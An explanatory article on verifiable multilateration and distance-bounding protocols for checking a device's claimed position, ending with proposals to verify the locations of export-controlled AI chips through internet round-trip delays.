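# Verifiable multilateration and its use for locating AI chips

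## How timing limits the distance a device can claim

Verifiable multilateration is a method for checking the position of a wireless device when the device's own report may be false. Srdjan Čapkun and Jean-Pierre Hubaux published it in 2005 and 2006 for networks of small radio sensors. Several trusted stations at known locations, called verifiers, each send the device a radio challenge and time its reply. The device can delay its reply to seem farther away than it is, but it cannot seem nearer, because it cannot reply to a challenge before receiving it. Researchers have since proposed using the same principle over the internet to check that export-controlled AI chips are where their owners say they are.

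Multilateration, the older part of the method, computes a position from measured distances. A device 60 m from a station lies somewhere on a circle of radius 60 m around it. A second station gives a second circle, which generally crosses the first at two points, and the distance from a third station shows which point is correct. In three dimensions, the circles become spheres and the calculation needs four stations. The calculation assumes that the measured distances are correct. Čapkun and Hubaux (2006) noted in *Secure Positioning in Wireless Networks* that earlier research had studied positioning only in settings without adversaries, and they asked who could falsify a distance and how.

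### Two kinds of attacker

The claimant is the device under examination. An internal attacker controls the claimant, either as its dishonest owner or as someone who has compromised it. This attacker has full access to the device, including its secret keys, and can therefore pass any test of identity. An example is a company that moves a tracked machine and wants the tracker to keep showing the old address. An external attacker doesn't have the keys, and instead jams, records, delays and replays signals to make an honest device appear to be somewhere it is not. A thief does this when relaying radio signals between a door and an entry card in its owner's pocket.

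Satellite positioning fails against both. Civilian GPS was not designed to resist fake signals, and most receivers of the time would accept a strong fake signal and ignore the weaker real one. A simulator that produced such signals cost $10,000 to $50,000, or $1,000 a month to rent, according to Čapkun and Hubaux. Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, now lets receivers check that navigation messages are genuine. This service became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). The check does not cover the timing that a receiver uses to calculate its distance to the satellite, so an attacker can retransmit genuine messages with altered timing, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026). A second Galileo service will authenticate the signal used to measure distance. Internal testing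 began in December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025), and Wang and colleagues still described the service as under development in August 2026.

None of this stops an internal attacker, because a satellite receiver computes its own position and its owner can report a different one. Authentic signals help an honest user know where the receiver is, but they give a distant authority no reason to believe the user's report. Čapkun and Hubaux allowed one exception, a device with a trusted hardware or software module that supplies the position.

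Systems in which the stations take the measurements look more promising, but their security depends largely on what the stations measure. Radio signals weaken with distance, so a station can use the strength of a received signal to estimate the transmitter's distance. A dishonest claimant can defeat this by misreporting its transmission power, and an outsider can defeat it by replaying the signal at a higher or lower strength.

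Ultrasound systems measure travel time instead. Sound travels only about 34 m in a tenth of a second, so cheap hardware can time it, but this slowness also makes the measurement easy to fake. *So Near and Yet So Far* (Clulow, Hancke and colleagues, 2006) describes how two attackers can place equipment beside two honest devices and relay the signal between them by radio, which is about a million times faster than sound, so the devices measure a distance of almost zero.

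No such shortcut exists for radio, since nothing can carry a message faster than light. An outsider can only add delay. A dishonest claimant still has room to cheat if the verifier relies on its word about when a signal arrived or left, and distance bounding, the timed challenge and response described below, removes that reliance. Čapkun and Hubaux, in *Secure positioning of wireless devices with application to sensor networks*, the 2005 conference version of their work, compared the techniques by what each attacker can do to them:

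| Technique | Dishonest claimant | External attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Signal strength | Can seem nearer or farther | Can make it seem nearer or farther |
| Ultrasound travel time | Can seem nearer or farther | Can make it seem nearer or farther |
| Radio travel time | Can seem nearer or farther | Can make it seem farther only |
| Ultrasound distance bounding | Can seem farther only | Can make it seem nearer or farther |
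| Radio distance bounding | Can seem farther only | Can make it seem farther only |
| Civilian GPS | Can report a false position | Can feed it a false position |

Only radio distance bounding rules out a falsely short distance in both columns. A device can still claim a falsely long distance, and addressing that takes several verifiers.

### The distance-bounding protocol

The cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum invented distance bounding to stop what they called mafia fraud. *Secure Localization in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Ammar, ElDawy and Youssef, 2009) describes this fraud as two accomplices standing between an honest device and an honest verifier and passing every message along. Ordinary authentication does not help, because every message that reaches the verifier is genuine. But relaying messages takes time, so Brands and Chaum had the verifier measure how long the device's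 replies take to arrive.

Čapkun and Hubaux adapted the protocol for radio. The claimant and the verifier share a secret key beforehand, and the exchange runs as follows.

1. The claimant picks a random number $N_u$ and sends the verifier a commitment to it. A commitment is a value, which a hash function can produce, that fixes the number without revealing it.
2. The verifier picks its own random number $N_v$ and sends it as the challenge. It starts a timer as the last bit leaves.
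3. The claimant immediately sends back $N_v \oplus N_u$. The symbol stands for exclusive or (XOR), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. A challenge of 1011 and a secret number of 0110 give the reply 1101.
4. The verifier stops the timer when the reply arrives and converts the time into a distance.
5. The claimant reveals $N_u$ and the value that opens the commitment. It adds a message authentication code, a check value that only a holder of the shared key can compute, over both random numbers. The verifier checks the code and checks that the opened commitment matches the $N_u$ in the timed reply.

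Only steps 2 to 4 are urgent. The slow cryptography comes before and after, where its duration does not matter.

The challenge is random because a claimant that could predict it could send a correct reply early and appear as close as it liked. The claimant must also return the bits in reverse order. The first bit of the reply then depends on the last bit of the challenge, so the claimant cannot begin replying while the challenge is still arriving.

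Randomness alone would not be enough, because the claimant chooses one of the two numbers in the reply. Without a commitment, a cheating claimant could send an arbitrary string $R$ before receiving the challenge $N_v$, then declare that its secret number was $N_v \oplus R$, and the reply would pass the arithmetic check. The commitment prevents this by making the claimant fix $N_u$ before it sees $N_v$. The commitment must also conceal $N_u$, or an outsider close to the verifier could combine $N_u$ with the challenge and reply before an honest claimant farther away.

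The authentication code in the last step ties the timed exchange to one key, so a stranger near the verifier cannot answer in the claimant's name. Clulow and colleagues explain why the code must also cover the challenge. An outsider might send the honest claimant a made-up challenge before the real one, learn the secret number from the reply, and use it to answer the verifier early. The claimant's code would then cover the made-up challenge, and the verifier would detect that this was not the challenge it sent.

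A device can still appear closer than it is if it replies early and guesses correctly. Brands and Chaum make this unlikely by splitting the exchange into many single-bit rounds, so the device has to guess right in every one. Tippenhauer and Capkun (2012), in *UWB-based secure ranging and localization*, put the chance of success at $2^{-b}$ for $b$ rounds, or less than one in a million for 20 rounds. That figure applies only to the bit-by-bit version. Čapkun and Hubaux instead put all the bits into one challenge and one reply, which Clulow and colleagues showed gives a guesser much better odds of shortening the measured distance somewhat.

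### From time to distance

The verifier converts its measurement with one formula:

$$d \le \frac{c\,(t_{\text{round}} - t_{\text{processing}})}{2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the claimant, $c$ is the speed of light, $t_{\text{round}}$ is the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, and $t_{\text{processing}}$ is the time the verifier allows the claimant to produce that reply. The formula divides by two because the signal covers the distance twice.

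Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, a billionth of a second. A challenge therefore takes 200 nanoseconds to reach a claimant 60 m away, and the reply takes another 200 to return. If the claimant needs 1 nanosecond to reply, the verifier measures 401, subtracts 1, and halves the rest to get the one-way time, which gives 60 m. If the claimant waits an extra 100 nanoseconds, the verifier gets 75 m. To appear at 45 m, the claimant would need its reply to arrive at 301 nanoseconds. But the challenge doesn't reach it until 200, so even an instantaneous reply cannot arrive before 400.

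Each nanosecond of error in the round-trip time shifts the measured distance by 15 cm, half of the 30 cm that light travels in that time. A good instrument keeps the error from the verifier's clock small enough to be harmless. The claimant's processing time is a harder problem, because the verifier cannot measure it and has to assume a value. If the verifier allows 50 nanoseconds and a dishonest claimant has faster hardware that replies at once, the claimant can appear 7.5 m closer than it is. If the verifier instead assumes zero processing time, the bound holds for any hardware. But an honest device that needs 50 nanoseconds then appears 7.5 m too far away, so the bound is tight only if the device replies almost instantly.

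Čapkun and Hubaux assumed that a claimant could complete its XOR step in a few nanoseconds, and they acknowledged that this would take dedicated hardware. Ultra-wideband radio, which uses very short pulses, gave this assumption some support. It already allowed tags the size of a wristwatch to measure a signal's flight time with nanosecond precision, although replying that quickly is harder than measuring that precisely. In *Realization of RF Distance Bounding* (2010), Rasmussen and Čapkun pointed out that the XOR itself is fast but that the device must first convert the radio signal into bits. That typically took 50 nanoseconds or more, and about 170 with all the conversion steps counted, which is equivalent to about 25 m of distance.

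They solved this by dropping the XOR. In their prototype, the claimant doesn't interpret the challenge during the timed phase. An analog circuit shifts the incoming signal to one of two other radio channels, chosen according to the claimant's secret bit, and sends it straight back. The reply therefore contains both the challenge and the secret, as in the original protocol. The device receives, processes and transmits in under 1 nanosecond, so a dishonest claimant with infinitely fast hardware could appear at most about 15 cm closer than it really is.

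### When the device reports its own delay

Authenticated ranging is a less demanding protocol that does not require an instant reply. The claimant takes as long as it needs, measures the time between receiving the challenge and sending its reply, and reports that time to the verifier with an authentication code. The verifier then subtracts it from the round-trip time. The claimant does not have to process the challenge within nanoseconds, though its clock must still be precise to the nanosecond.

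Authenticated ranging allows a device to answer slowly, because the device reports its processing time and the verifier subtracts it from the round trip. The commercial ultra-wideband devices that Tippenhauer and Capkun worked with took about 75,000 nanoseconds to answer. At 60 m the round trip takes 75,400 nanoseconds, and subtracting the reported 75,000 leaves 400, which correctly gives 60 m. An external attacker cannot alter the reported time without the key. It can delay the signals, but this lengthens the round trip without changing the report, so the device only seems farther away. Authenticated ranging is therefore essentially as strong as distance bounding against external attackers.

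Authenticated ranging cannot set a reliable upper limit on a device's distance if its owner is dishonest. The same device could report a delay of 75,300 nanoseconds, which the verifier would subtract, concluding that the device was 15 m away. The authentication code would still be valid, because it proves only which device sent the number. Overstating the delay by 75,000 nanoseconds would make the device appear more than 11 km closer than it is. Authenticated ranging therefore suits an operator who locates its own equipment and fears interference, but an inspector who distrusts the owner needs distance bounding.

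Current products mostly address the first situation. In standard two-way ranging, which Bluetooth's Channel Sounding feature uses, the answering device reports its own reply time, as Anliker, Coppola and colleagues explain in *Security Analysis of Time-of-Arrival Estimation...* (2026). The initiating device then corrects that time for the difference in speed between the two clocks. Without this correction, a clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million would misstate a 75-microsecond delay by 1.5 nanoseconds, and the measured distance would be off by about 22 cm. Trusting the reported time is reasonable when a phone serves as a key, because the phone's owner wants the lock to measure correctly and the threat is a thief between the phone and the lock.

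A signal cannot travel faster than light, but this limit protects the verifier only as well as its receiver can tell when the signal arrived. In the 2018 talk *On Secure Positioning*, Čapkun said that no fully secure distance measurement or positioning system had existed until then. A receiver usually finds the arrival time by comparing the incoming waveform with a stored copy to find the best match. Narrow-band radio such as Bluetooth spreads each symbol over a longer time, and an attacker who reshapes the waveform can make the best match appear earlier. In simulations by Anliker and colleagues, this shortened the measured distance by up to 18 m. Ultra-wideband symbols last only nanoseconds, and if the receiver is configured cautiously, an attacker cannot make the match appear earlier without knowing the random symbols beforehand.

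## How several verifiers check a position

A claimant can still exaggerate its distance from any one verifier. Verifiable multilateration limits this by combining bounds from several verifiers. If the claimant reports a false position inside the triangle formed by three verifiers, that position is closer to at least one of them than the true position is. The claimant would then have to fake a shorter distance to that verifier, which it cannot do.

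Capkun and Hubaux first proposed verifying positions by multilateration in a 2004 technical report, *Securing position and distance verification in wireless networks*. They presented the full method at the networking conference INFOCOM in 2005 and published the journal version in February 2006.

### The algorithm

A central authority knows where the verifiers are and collects their measurements. In two dimensions, the check runs as follows.

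1. Every verifier within radio range of the claimant performs distance bounding and sends its result, $b_i$, to the authority. There must be at least three.
2. The authority finds the point $(x, y)$ that best fits all the bounds. With verifier $i$ at $(x_i, y_i)$, this is the point that minimizes the sum of squared mismatches:

$$\sum_i \left(b_i - \sqrt{(x - x_i)^2 + (y - y_i)^2}\right)^2$$

3. The authority measures the distance from this estimate to each verifier and compares it with that verifier's bound. If any pair differs by more than a tolerance $\delta$, it rejects the position. This is the δ-test.
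4. The authority checks that the estimate lies inside at least one verification triangle, meaning a triangle with verifiers at its three corners. If not, it rejects the position.

Each verifier times a round trip on its own clock, so the verifiers do not need tightly synchronized clocks. In three dimensions, the four verifiers form a triangular pyramid, and the estimated position must lie inside it.

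Three verifiers can reveal that someone has lengthened a distance, but not always which distance. With more verifiers, the authority can compute the position separately in each triangle they form. It trusts the bounds from triangles that give consistent positions, discards any bounds that conflict with those, and computes the position again.

### Why a false position inside the triangle fails

Let $P$ be the claimant's true position and $P'$ a false position inside the triangle. The claim passes only if each verifier measures its distance to $P'$ rather than to $P$. Since the claimant can lengthen a measured distance but not shorten it, this is possible only if $P'$ is at least as far as $P$ from every verifier.

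The perpendicular bisector of the line segment from $P$ to $P'$ contains all the points equally far from both. Points on one side of it are nearer to $P$, and points on the other side are nearer to $P'$. If every verifier were at least as near to $P$ as to $P'$, all three would lie on $P$'s side or on the line itself. So would the whole triangle, because a triangle cannot cross a straight line when none of its corners are beyond it. But $P'$ is on the other side, so it would be outside the triangle, which contradicts the starting assumption. At least one verifier must therefore be nearer to $P'$, and the claim fails.

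The argument requires the claimed position to be inside the triangle, but the claimant's true position $P$ can be anywhere. Čapkun and Hubaux gave a different proof, using three circles that meet at the true position. Their proof covers the case where the true and claimed positions are both inside the triangle, and they noted that a similar theorem holds for a claimant outside. The bisector argument covers both cases at once, and in three dimensions a plane replaces the line. It also covers an external attacker who interferes with an honest device, since that attacker can only add delay.

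### A worked example

Suppose verifiers A, B and C are at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (50, 80), in meters, and the claimant is at (50, 30). The table gives the distance each verifier should measure for the true position and for two false ones.

| Position | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: (50, 30) | 58.3 m | 58.3 m | 50.0 m |
| False: (60, 30) | 67.1 m | 50.0 m | 51.0 m |
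| False: (50, −100) | 111.8 m | 111.8 m | 180.0 m |

To claim (60, 30), only 10 m away, the claimant can delay its replies to A and C. But B would have to measure 50.0 m instead of 58.3 m, so the reply to B would have to arrive about 55 nanoseconds earlier than is possible at the speed of light.

The claimant might instead lengthen one measured distance. If it waits an extra 100 nanoseconds before replying to C, that measurement becomes 65 m while the other two stay at 58.3 m. No point fits all three measurements. The best estimate is about (50, 18.5), which is 53.3 m from A and B and 61.5 m from C. These distances differ from the measured ones by 5.0, 5.0 and 3.5 m, so the authority rejects the position if $\delta$ is less than 5 m.

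The claim of (50, −100) differs because it lengthens all three distances. The claimant adds about 357 nanoseconds to its replies to A and B and 867 to its reply to C. The three distances then agree exactly, so the claim passes the δ-test. The authority must reject this position because it lies outside the triangle.

That rejection does not prove dishonesty, since an honest device at (50, −100) would produce the same three measurements. Monga and Sicari (2009) therefore used three verdicts in *On the Impact of Localization Data in Wireless Sensor Networks*. A position that fails the δ-test is "malicious". A position that passes is "robust" if it lies inside at least one triangle and "unknown" if it lies outside all of them.

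### Measurement error

The tolerance $\delta$ has to allow for ordinary measurement error. Čapkun and Hubaux set it at $3\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the computed position, and expected an honest device's true position to lie within that distance of the computed one 99.7% of the time. They estimated $\sigma$ from published indoor measurements of ultra-wideband tags at distances of up to 50 m. This standard deviation was below 0.5 m in the middle of the triangle and rose to about 1 m near the stations.

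The authority has to choose one value of $\delta$ for the whole triangle. If the tolerance varied with the computed position, an attacker could shift the estimate to a place with a looser test. A $\sigma$ of 1 m gives a $\delta$ of 3 m.

A larger tolerance rejects fewer honest devices but lets dishonest ones shift their estimated positions further. The shift can exceed $\delta$ because the least-squares calculation spreads the error from one lengthened distance over all three mismatches. In the example above, the 100-nanosecond delay moved the estimate by 11.5 m but caused no mismatch greater than about 5 m. With $\delta$ at 3 m, a shorter delay could still move an accepted position by about 6 m. The check therefore limits how far a claimant can move its position within the triangle, and that limit depends on the precision of the clocks and radios.

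The calculation can also introduce error. Monga and Sicari simulated a claimant at the center of a 100 m square, with timing errors of 2 nanoseconds, and used a randomized search to find the best-fitting point. With three verifiers, the only workable tolerance was about 35 m, and the authority classed about 90% of honest claimants as unknown. The geometry can't explain this result, because the claimants were well inside the triangle, and neither can the clocks, because 2 nanoseconds corresponds to less than a meter. The likely cause is the search, whose error Monga and Sicari found to be critical. Adding a fourth verifier, so that each corner of the square had one, removed the unknown verdicts and made tolerances of up to 2.5 m workable. Some dishonest claimants still passed, but with $\delta$ at 1 m or less, their accepted positions were always within 1 m of their true positions.

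### Positions outside the triangle

A dishonest claimant may settle for a verdict of "unknown" if the authority sometimes uses unknown positions. The false position must still be farther from every verifier than the true one, and within the verifiers' radio range $R$, because they could not hear a device beyond that range.

*A localization game in wireless sensor networks* (Gatti, Monga and Sicari, 2010) models this as a game in which the verifiers choose their positions and the claimant chooses a true and a false position as far apart as possible. It found that well-placed verifiers limit this separation to at most 25% of the radio range $R$, and that tripling the number of verifiers halves it. *Security Games for Node Localization through Verifiable Multilateration* (Basilico, Gatti and colleagues, 2014) found that regions of unknown positions can make up as much as 40% of the area. The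 best arrangement of three verifiers is an equilateral triangle with sides of length $R$, and Basilico and colleagues put the greatest separation there at about $0.27R$. For a radio range of 250 m, that is about 68 m.

Verifiers can limit deception much more if the claimant cannot predict where they will be. In *A Game Theoretical Analysis of Localization Security in Wireless Sensor Networks*, Gatti, Monga and Sicari let the verifiers rotate their triangle by a random angle around a fixed center. The claimant's expected deception fell from about $0.25R$ to $0.001R$, because a false position that works for one orientation usually fails in another. This requires verifiers that can move, or a large set from which the authority can choose at random. An authority can also avoid the problem by refusing every unknown position, but it then cannot serve honest devices outside the triangles.

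Covering a large area with trusted verifiers is expensive, so Čapkun and Hubaux also designed SPINE, a system in which small sensors verify one another. Each sensor measures distance bounds to its neighbors. The system checks each distance using triangles of nearby sensors, then computes positions from the distances that pass. In simulations, Čapkun and Hubaux scattered 50 to 500 sensors with a 25 m range at random over a 100 m square. With 80 sensors, each had an average of ten neighbors, but an average of ten verifiable distances required at least 110 sensors. With 120, most sensors were inside at least one triangle, though those near the edges remained exposed and needed trusted stations at the boundary. If a distance is surrounded by $k$ triangles with no sensors in common, the check withstands up to $2k$ lengthened distances. However, a sensor acting as a verifier may itself be compromised,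 and one compromised sensor can defeat a check that relies on a single triangle. Čapkun and Hubaux considered colluding sensors the most serious threat to the system.

### One key in one device

The proof assumes that all the verifiers are timing the same device. The only evidence for this is that the replies are authenticated with a secret key, so the guarantee holds only if exactly one device has that key.

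Suppose an attacker copies the key into three devices and puts one beside each verifier in the worked example. To claim the position (60, 30), the attacker has the copy at A wait 447 nanoseconds before replying, the copy at B wait 333 and the copy at C wait 340. The verifiers measure 67.1, 50.0 and 51.0 m, the correct distances for a device at (60, 30). Each copy has only made itself seem farther away, which distance bounding does not prevent. The authority accepts the position even though no device is there, and the attacker could have chosen any other point in the triangle.

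Čapkun and Hubaux proposed two remedies. One is tamper-resistant hardware, which keeps the owner from extracting the key or cloning the device. They acknowledged, citing earlier research, that such hardware can be defeated. The hardware also has to keep the one-time number $N_u$ secret until the timed exchange. If the owner can read it earlier, accomplices beside the verifiers can use it to answer on time. The genuine device can then supply the authentication code from far away, because that step has no tight deadline.

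The other remedy is device fingerprinting, in which the verifiers identify a transmitter by distinctive features of its radio signal. Mobile phone operators used this against cloned phones, which had the same electronic identity as the original but transmitted slightly differently. In the example, A, B and C would record three different fingerprints for what should be one device. Fingerprinting could expose accomplices as well as copies, if the attacker cannot imitate the fingerprint.

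### When position is the only credential

Some cryptographers have asked whether a device could prove its position without any secret key, so that anyone at the right place would pass and anyone elsewhere would fail. A military base, for example, might want to receive messages that only someone physically present can read, even if an enemy has stolen the base's keys. In *Position Based Cryptography*, Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009) proved that position cannot be verified this way with ordinary messages if several attackers can cooperate.

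The proof describes an attack that works against every protocol. The attackers draw a small sphere around the claimed position, with all the verifiers outside it, and place an accomplice where the line from each verifier to that position crosses the sphere. Let $T$ be the time a signal takes to travel from a verifier to the claimed position, and $\alpha$ the time it takes to travel from the sphere to its center. The attack goes as follows.

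- A challenge reaches the nearest accomplice at $T - \alpha$, slightly before it would have reached an honest device.
- That accomplice forwards it to the others. No two of them are more than $2\alpha$ apart, so by adding suitable delays they can all have the challenge exactly $2\alpha$ later.
- Each accomplice now knows everything an honest device would know and computes the same reply. The reply takes $T - \alpha$ to get back to the verifier.

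The total is $(T - \alpha) + 2\alpha + (T - \alpha) = 2T$, exactly the time an honest device would need. The verifiers therefore cannot distinguish the accomplices from an honest device, no matter what they ask or how hard the computation is. The attack never needs more accomplices than there are verifiers.

This theorem doesn't contradict the triangle proof, because in verifiable multilateration accomplices can produce valid replies only if they have copies of the key or help from the device that holds it. Chandran and colleagues noted that giving each device unclonable, tamper-proof hardware with a secret inside would avoid the problem, but they set that option aside because they wanted position to be the only credential. They showed that without such a secret, no improvement in timing or geometry can stop colluders.

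They did find one way to avoid giving the device a secret key, by assuming that attackers have limited storage. On a line between two verifiers, one verifier broadcasts a very long random string and the other sends a short key, timed so that both reach the claimed position together. A device there can use the key to pick out the right part of the string as it passes. An accomplice closer to the first verifier sees the string before the key arrives and cannot store enough of it to answer later. In a later paper on quantum methods, Buhrman, Chandran and their coauthors considered this assumption relatively hard to justify in practice.

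*Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) examined whether quantum messages would help. In the classical attack, each accomplice must keep a message and also forward it, but nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. In the paper's simplest scheme, one verifier sends a quantum particle that encodes a bit, and the other sends the measurement setting needed to read it. Both arrive at the claimed position at the same time, and the device there reads the bit and reports it to both verifiers. An accomplice who intercepts the particle does not yet have the setting and must either hold the particle or pass it on. Cheaters succeed at most about 89% of the time in one round, and at most about 0.3% of the time over 50 rounds.

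This holds only if the accomplices share no entanglement, a quantum link between particles that lets them transfer a particle's state without sending the particle. With enough entanglement, they can break any scheme of this kind. *Arbitrarily Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification in a Single Execution* (2026) notes that one entangled pair is enough to defeat the simplest scheme. A modified scheme, in which the setting depends on $n$ ordinary bits, withstands an amount of entanglement that grows in proportion to $n$, so the verifiers can use more bits to increase the entanglement an attack needs.

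Laboratory tests have begun to show how much entanglement an attack can require. In *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States* (2026), two verifiers authenticated a position to within 75 m in a few seconds. A successful attack would have needed at least 10 million perfect entangled pairs per second, more than a hundred times what current equipment can distribute. In *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (2026), Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues placed verifiers 195 m apart and removed the need to trust the quantum hardware, but they showed security only against attackers with very little entanglement.

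*Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification* (Behera and Goyal, 2026) proposes sending the challenge at a random moment, so that an attack requires more entanglement. Accomplices must be ready at every possible moment and use up entanglement each time, while the honest device acts only once. If time were perfectly continuous, no finite amount of entanglement would be enough. With real clocks the amount needed is finite, but it grows as the clocks become more precise.

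Most of these schemes send quantum particles between the verifiers and the device, and many particles are lost over long distances. *Classical Verifier Position Verification from Non-Local Games* (Kon, Kaleoglu and Chakraborty, 2026) proposes keeping the quantum equipment at the location being checked, such as a data center, and exchanging only ordinary messages with the verifiers. The site would need several devices that share entangled particles. A site with only conventional electronics still has to rely on a secret key and on hardware that protects the key.

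## Locating AI chips by internet delay

AI chips in data centers have no radio link to nearby verifiers, but they are connected to the internet, and there too a chip cannot reply to a challenge before receiving it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed using reply times to enforce export controls. The United States restricts where its most advanced AI chips may go, but officials have no reliable way to find out where a chip ends up after it is sold. In delay-based location verification, trusted computers at known places, called landmark servers, time the chip's replies and calculate how far away it could be.

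### The timed exchange

Each chip has a secret identity key that the manufacturer installs and that the owner should not be able to read. The chip signs messages with this key, and a landmark server can check the signatures without knowing the key. A later implementation memo, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describe the exchange in more detail. It runs roughly as follows.

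1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark server, and each side proves its identity to the other.
2. That server passes the chip's internet address to other landmarks near the chip's claimed location.
3. Each landmark sends the chip a challenge and starts a timer.
4. The chip signs a reply with its identity key and sends it back.
5. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.
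6. The landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and converts the shortest round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Keeping only the shortest time is safe because congestion and detours can lengthen a round trip but never shorten it. All 20 measurements give valid upper limits on the distance, and the shortest gives the tightest one.

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which cannot run this exchange alone. An ordinary processor (CPU) in the same server handles the network connection and relays the GPU's signed replies. The implementation memo requires that the CPU never hold the identity key, because a CPU with the key could answer without the GPU, and the landmark would then be locating the CPU instead. If only the GPU can sign, the owner gains nothing by moving the two apart, because every challenge must still travel to the GPU and back. Some newer products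 put the CPU and GPU together, which also limits the distance between them.

If the chip uses the result to decide whether it may operate, the landmarks must also authenticate themselves to the chip. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus warned that a private data center could otherwise impersonate the servers the chip tries to reach.

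### From delay to distance

The calculation is the same as for radio, with $v$ as the assumed speed of the signal:

$$D = v \times \frac{t_{\text{round}}}{2}$$

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms) in optical fiber and 300 km per ms in a vacuum. A round trip of 10 ms means 5 ms each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away at fiber speed, or 1,500 km at vacuum speed.

This formula does not subtract the time the chip takes to reply, so fast hardware cannot make the chip seem closer than it is. In radio distance bounding, even a 50-nanosecond delay mattered. With internet delay, a chip that takes a millisecond to sign its reply appears only 100 km farther away at the speed of light in fiber, so the signature can be part of the timed reply.

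Only the vacuum figure is a physical limit. Radio and laser links can carry a signal faster than fiber, so a chip with such a link could be farther away than the fiber calculation allows. But real internet traffic is much slower than either figure, because it passes through routers and rarely takes the direct path. IAPS traced one possible route from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covered 11,050 km instead of about 7,500 km. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS expected that using the vacuum figure would often, perhaps more than half the time, leave honest chips unable to prove their location.

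### Ruling out a forbidden country

An export authority may only need to know that a chip is not in a forbidden country. One nearby landmark can be enough to show this, if no forbidden territory lies within the maximum distance implied by the chip's reply time. This method uses distance bounding but does not need the triangle of landmarks used in verifiable multilateration. The owner cannot cheat by delaying replies, since a delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be.

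IAPS illustrated this with two hypothetical chips sold to a Japanese company and a landmark in Osaka, using real average delays between cities. One chip is in Tokyo, where the company said it would be. Its signal takes 4.665 ms each way, which gives a maximum distance of 933 km at fiber speed. That excludes China but not North Korea, though IAPS considered it extremely unlikely that a chip there could respond so quickly. The company has secretly resold the other chip, which is now in Shanghai. Its one-way delay of 24.24 ms gives a maximum distance of 4,848 km, a range that includes Japan and much of China. The chip could therefore be in either country, and IAPS would treat the owner's failure to show that it isn't in China as grounds for an investigation.

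The favorable result for Tokyo depends on assuming that signals travel at fiber speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, 4.665 ms corresponds to about 1,400 km, and Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka. The measurement could then not show that the honest chip is outside Shanghai, let alone outside China. A landmark in Tokyo would solve this, because a 2 ms round trip would place the chip within 300 km of it even at vacuum speed.

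Locating chips near a border requires much shorter delays. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad. To show that a chip is in Gdansk rather than Kaliningrad, a landmark beside the Gdansk data center would need to measure a round trip, including the time the chip takes to sign, of less than 1 ms if signals are assumed to travel at fiber speed, or less than about 0.7 ms if they are assumed to travel at vacuum speed. The implementation memo suggests adding satellite positioning with authenticated signals at such sites.

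IAPS estimated that several dozen landmarks at most would cover the world. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need a few each, but many cities in East Asia and Eastern Europe would need their own. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers.

The basic exchange already works on existing hardware. Transformer describes a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips that used rented Google cloud servers as landmarks, so the landmarks may not need new buildings or machines. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call this prototype rudimentary. They add that a chip can answer only once it is installed and connected to a network, so the method cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage.

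### Finding where a chip is

Locating a chip, or confirming that it is at a particular address, is harder and takes several landmarks. The δ-test from verifiable multilateration does not work over the internet, because its tolerance is so small that even an honest device passes only if its measurements are nearly correct.

Internet delay can make two places seem much farther apart than they are. Seoul and Shanghai are about 870 km apart, but according to IAPS, the average round trip between them was about 356 ms. That is slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. At fiber speed, a 356 ms round trip corresponds to a distance of 35,600 km, although no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. A location check with enough tolerance to accept this measurement would also accept a false claim to be anywhere on Earth.

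Internet systems can instead treat each measurement purely as an upper limit. Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024), in *BFT-PoLoc*, designed such a system for checking the locations of computers in blockchain networks. It calculates how far the claimant could be from the place it claims. Suppose a landmark is at distance $a$ from the claimed place and its measurement puts the claimant at most $D$ away. In a direction at angle $\alpha$ from the line pointing directly away from the landmark, the claimant can be at most this far from the claimed place:

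$$R = \sqrt{D^2 - a^2\sin^2\alpha} - a\cos\alpha$$

With $a$ = 200 km and $D$ = 500 km, the claimant could be up to 300 km from its claimed location in the direction away from the landmark, and up to 700 km in the opposite direction. Adding landmarks can reduce the greatest possible error. With four landmarks, 200 km to the north, east, south and west of the claimed location and each with the same 500 km limit, it is about 340 km. This figure is called the uncertainty, and the system accepts a claim only if the uncertainty is small enough. A claimant that delays its replies increases $D$ and therefore the uncertainty, which makes its claim less likely to pass.

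Sheng and colleagues also replaced the fixed fiber speed with a curve based on measured delays. Each landmark measures the delay to many servers at known places and records the greatest distance found for each delay. In one set of measurements, a 30 ms round trip corresponded to distances from about 400 to 1,500 km, so the curve allows 1,500 km, while the fiber formula would allow 3,000 km. With 450 landmarks, the curve brought the uncertainty below 1,000 km for 95% of honest claimants in the United States, compared with 67% for the fiber formula.

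The number of landmarks made a large difference:

| Landmarks | Honest claimants with uncertainty below 100 km | Honest claimants with uncertainty below 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20% | 80% |
| 37 | 25% | 85% |
| 450 | 45% | 95% |

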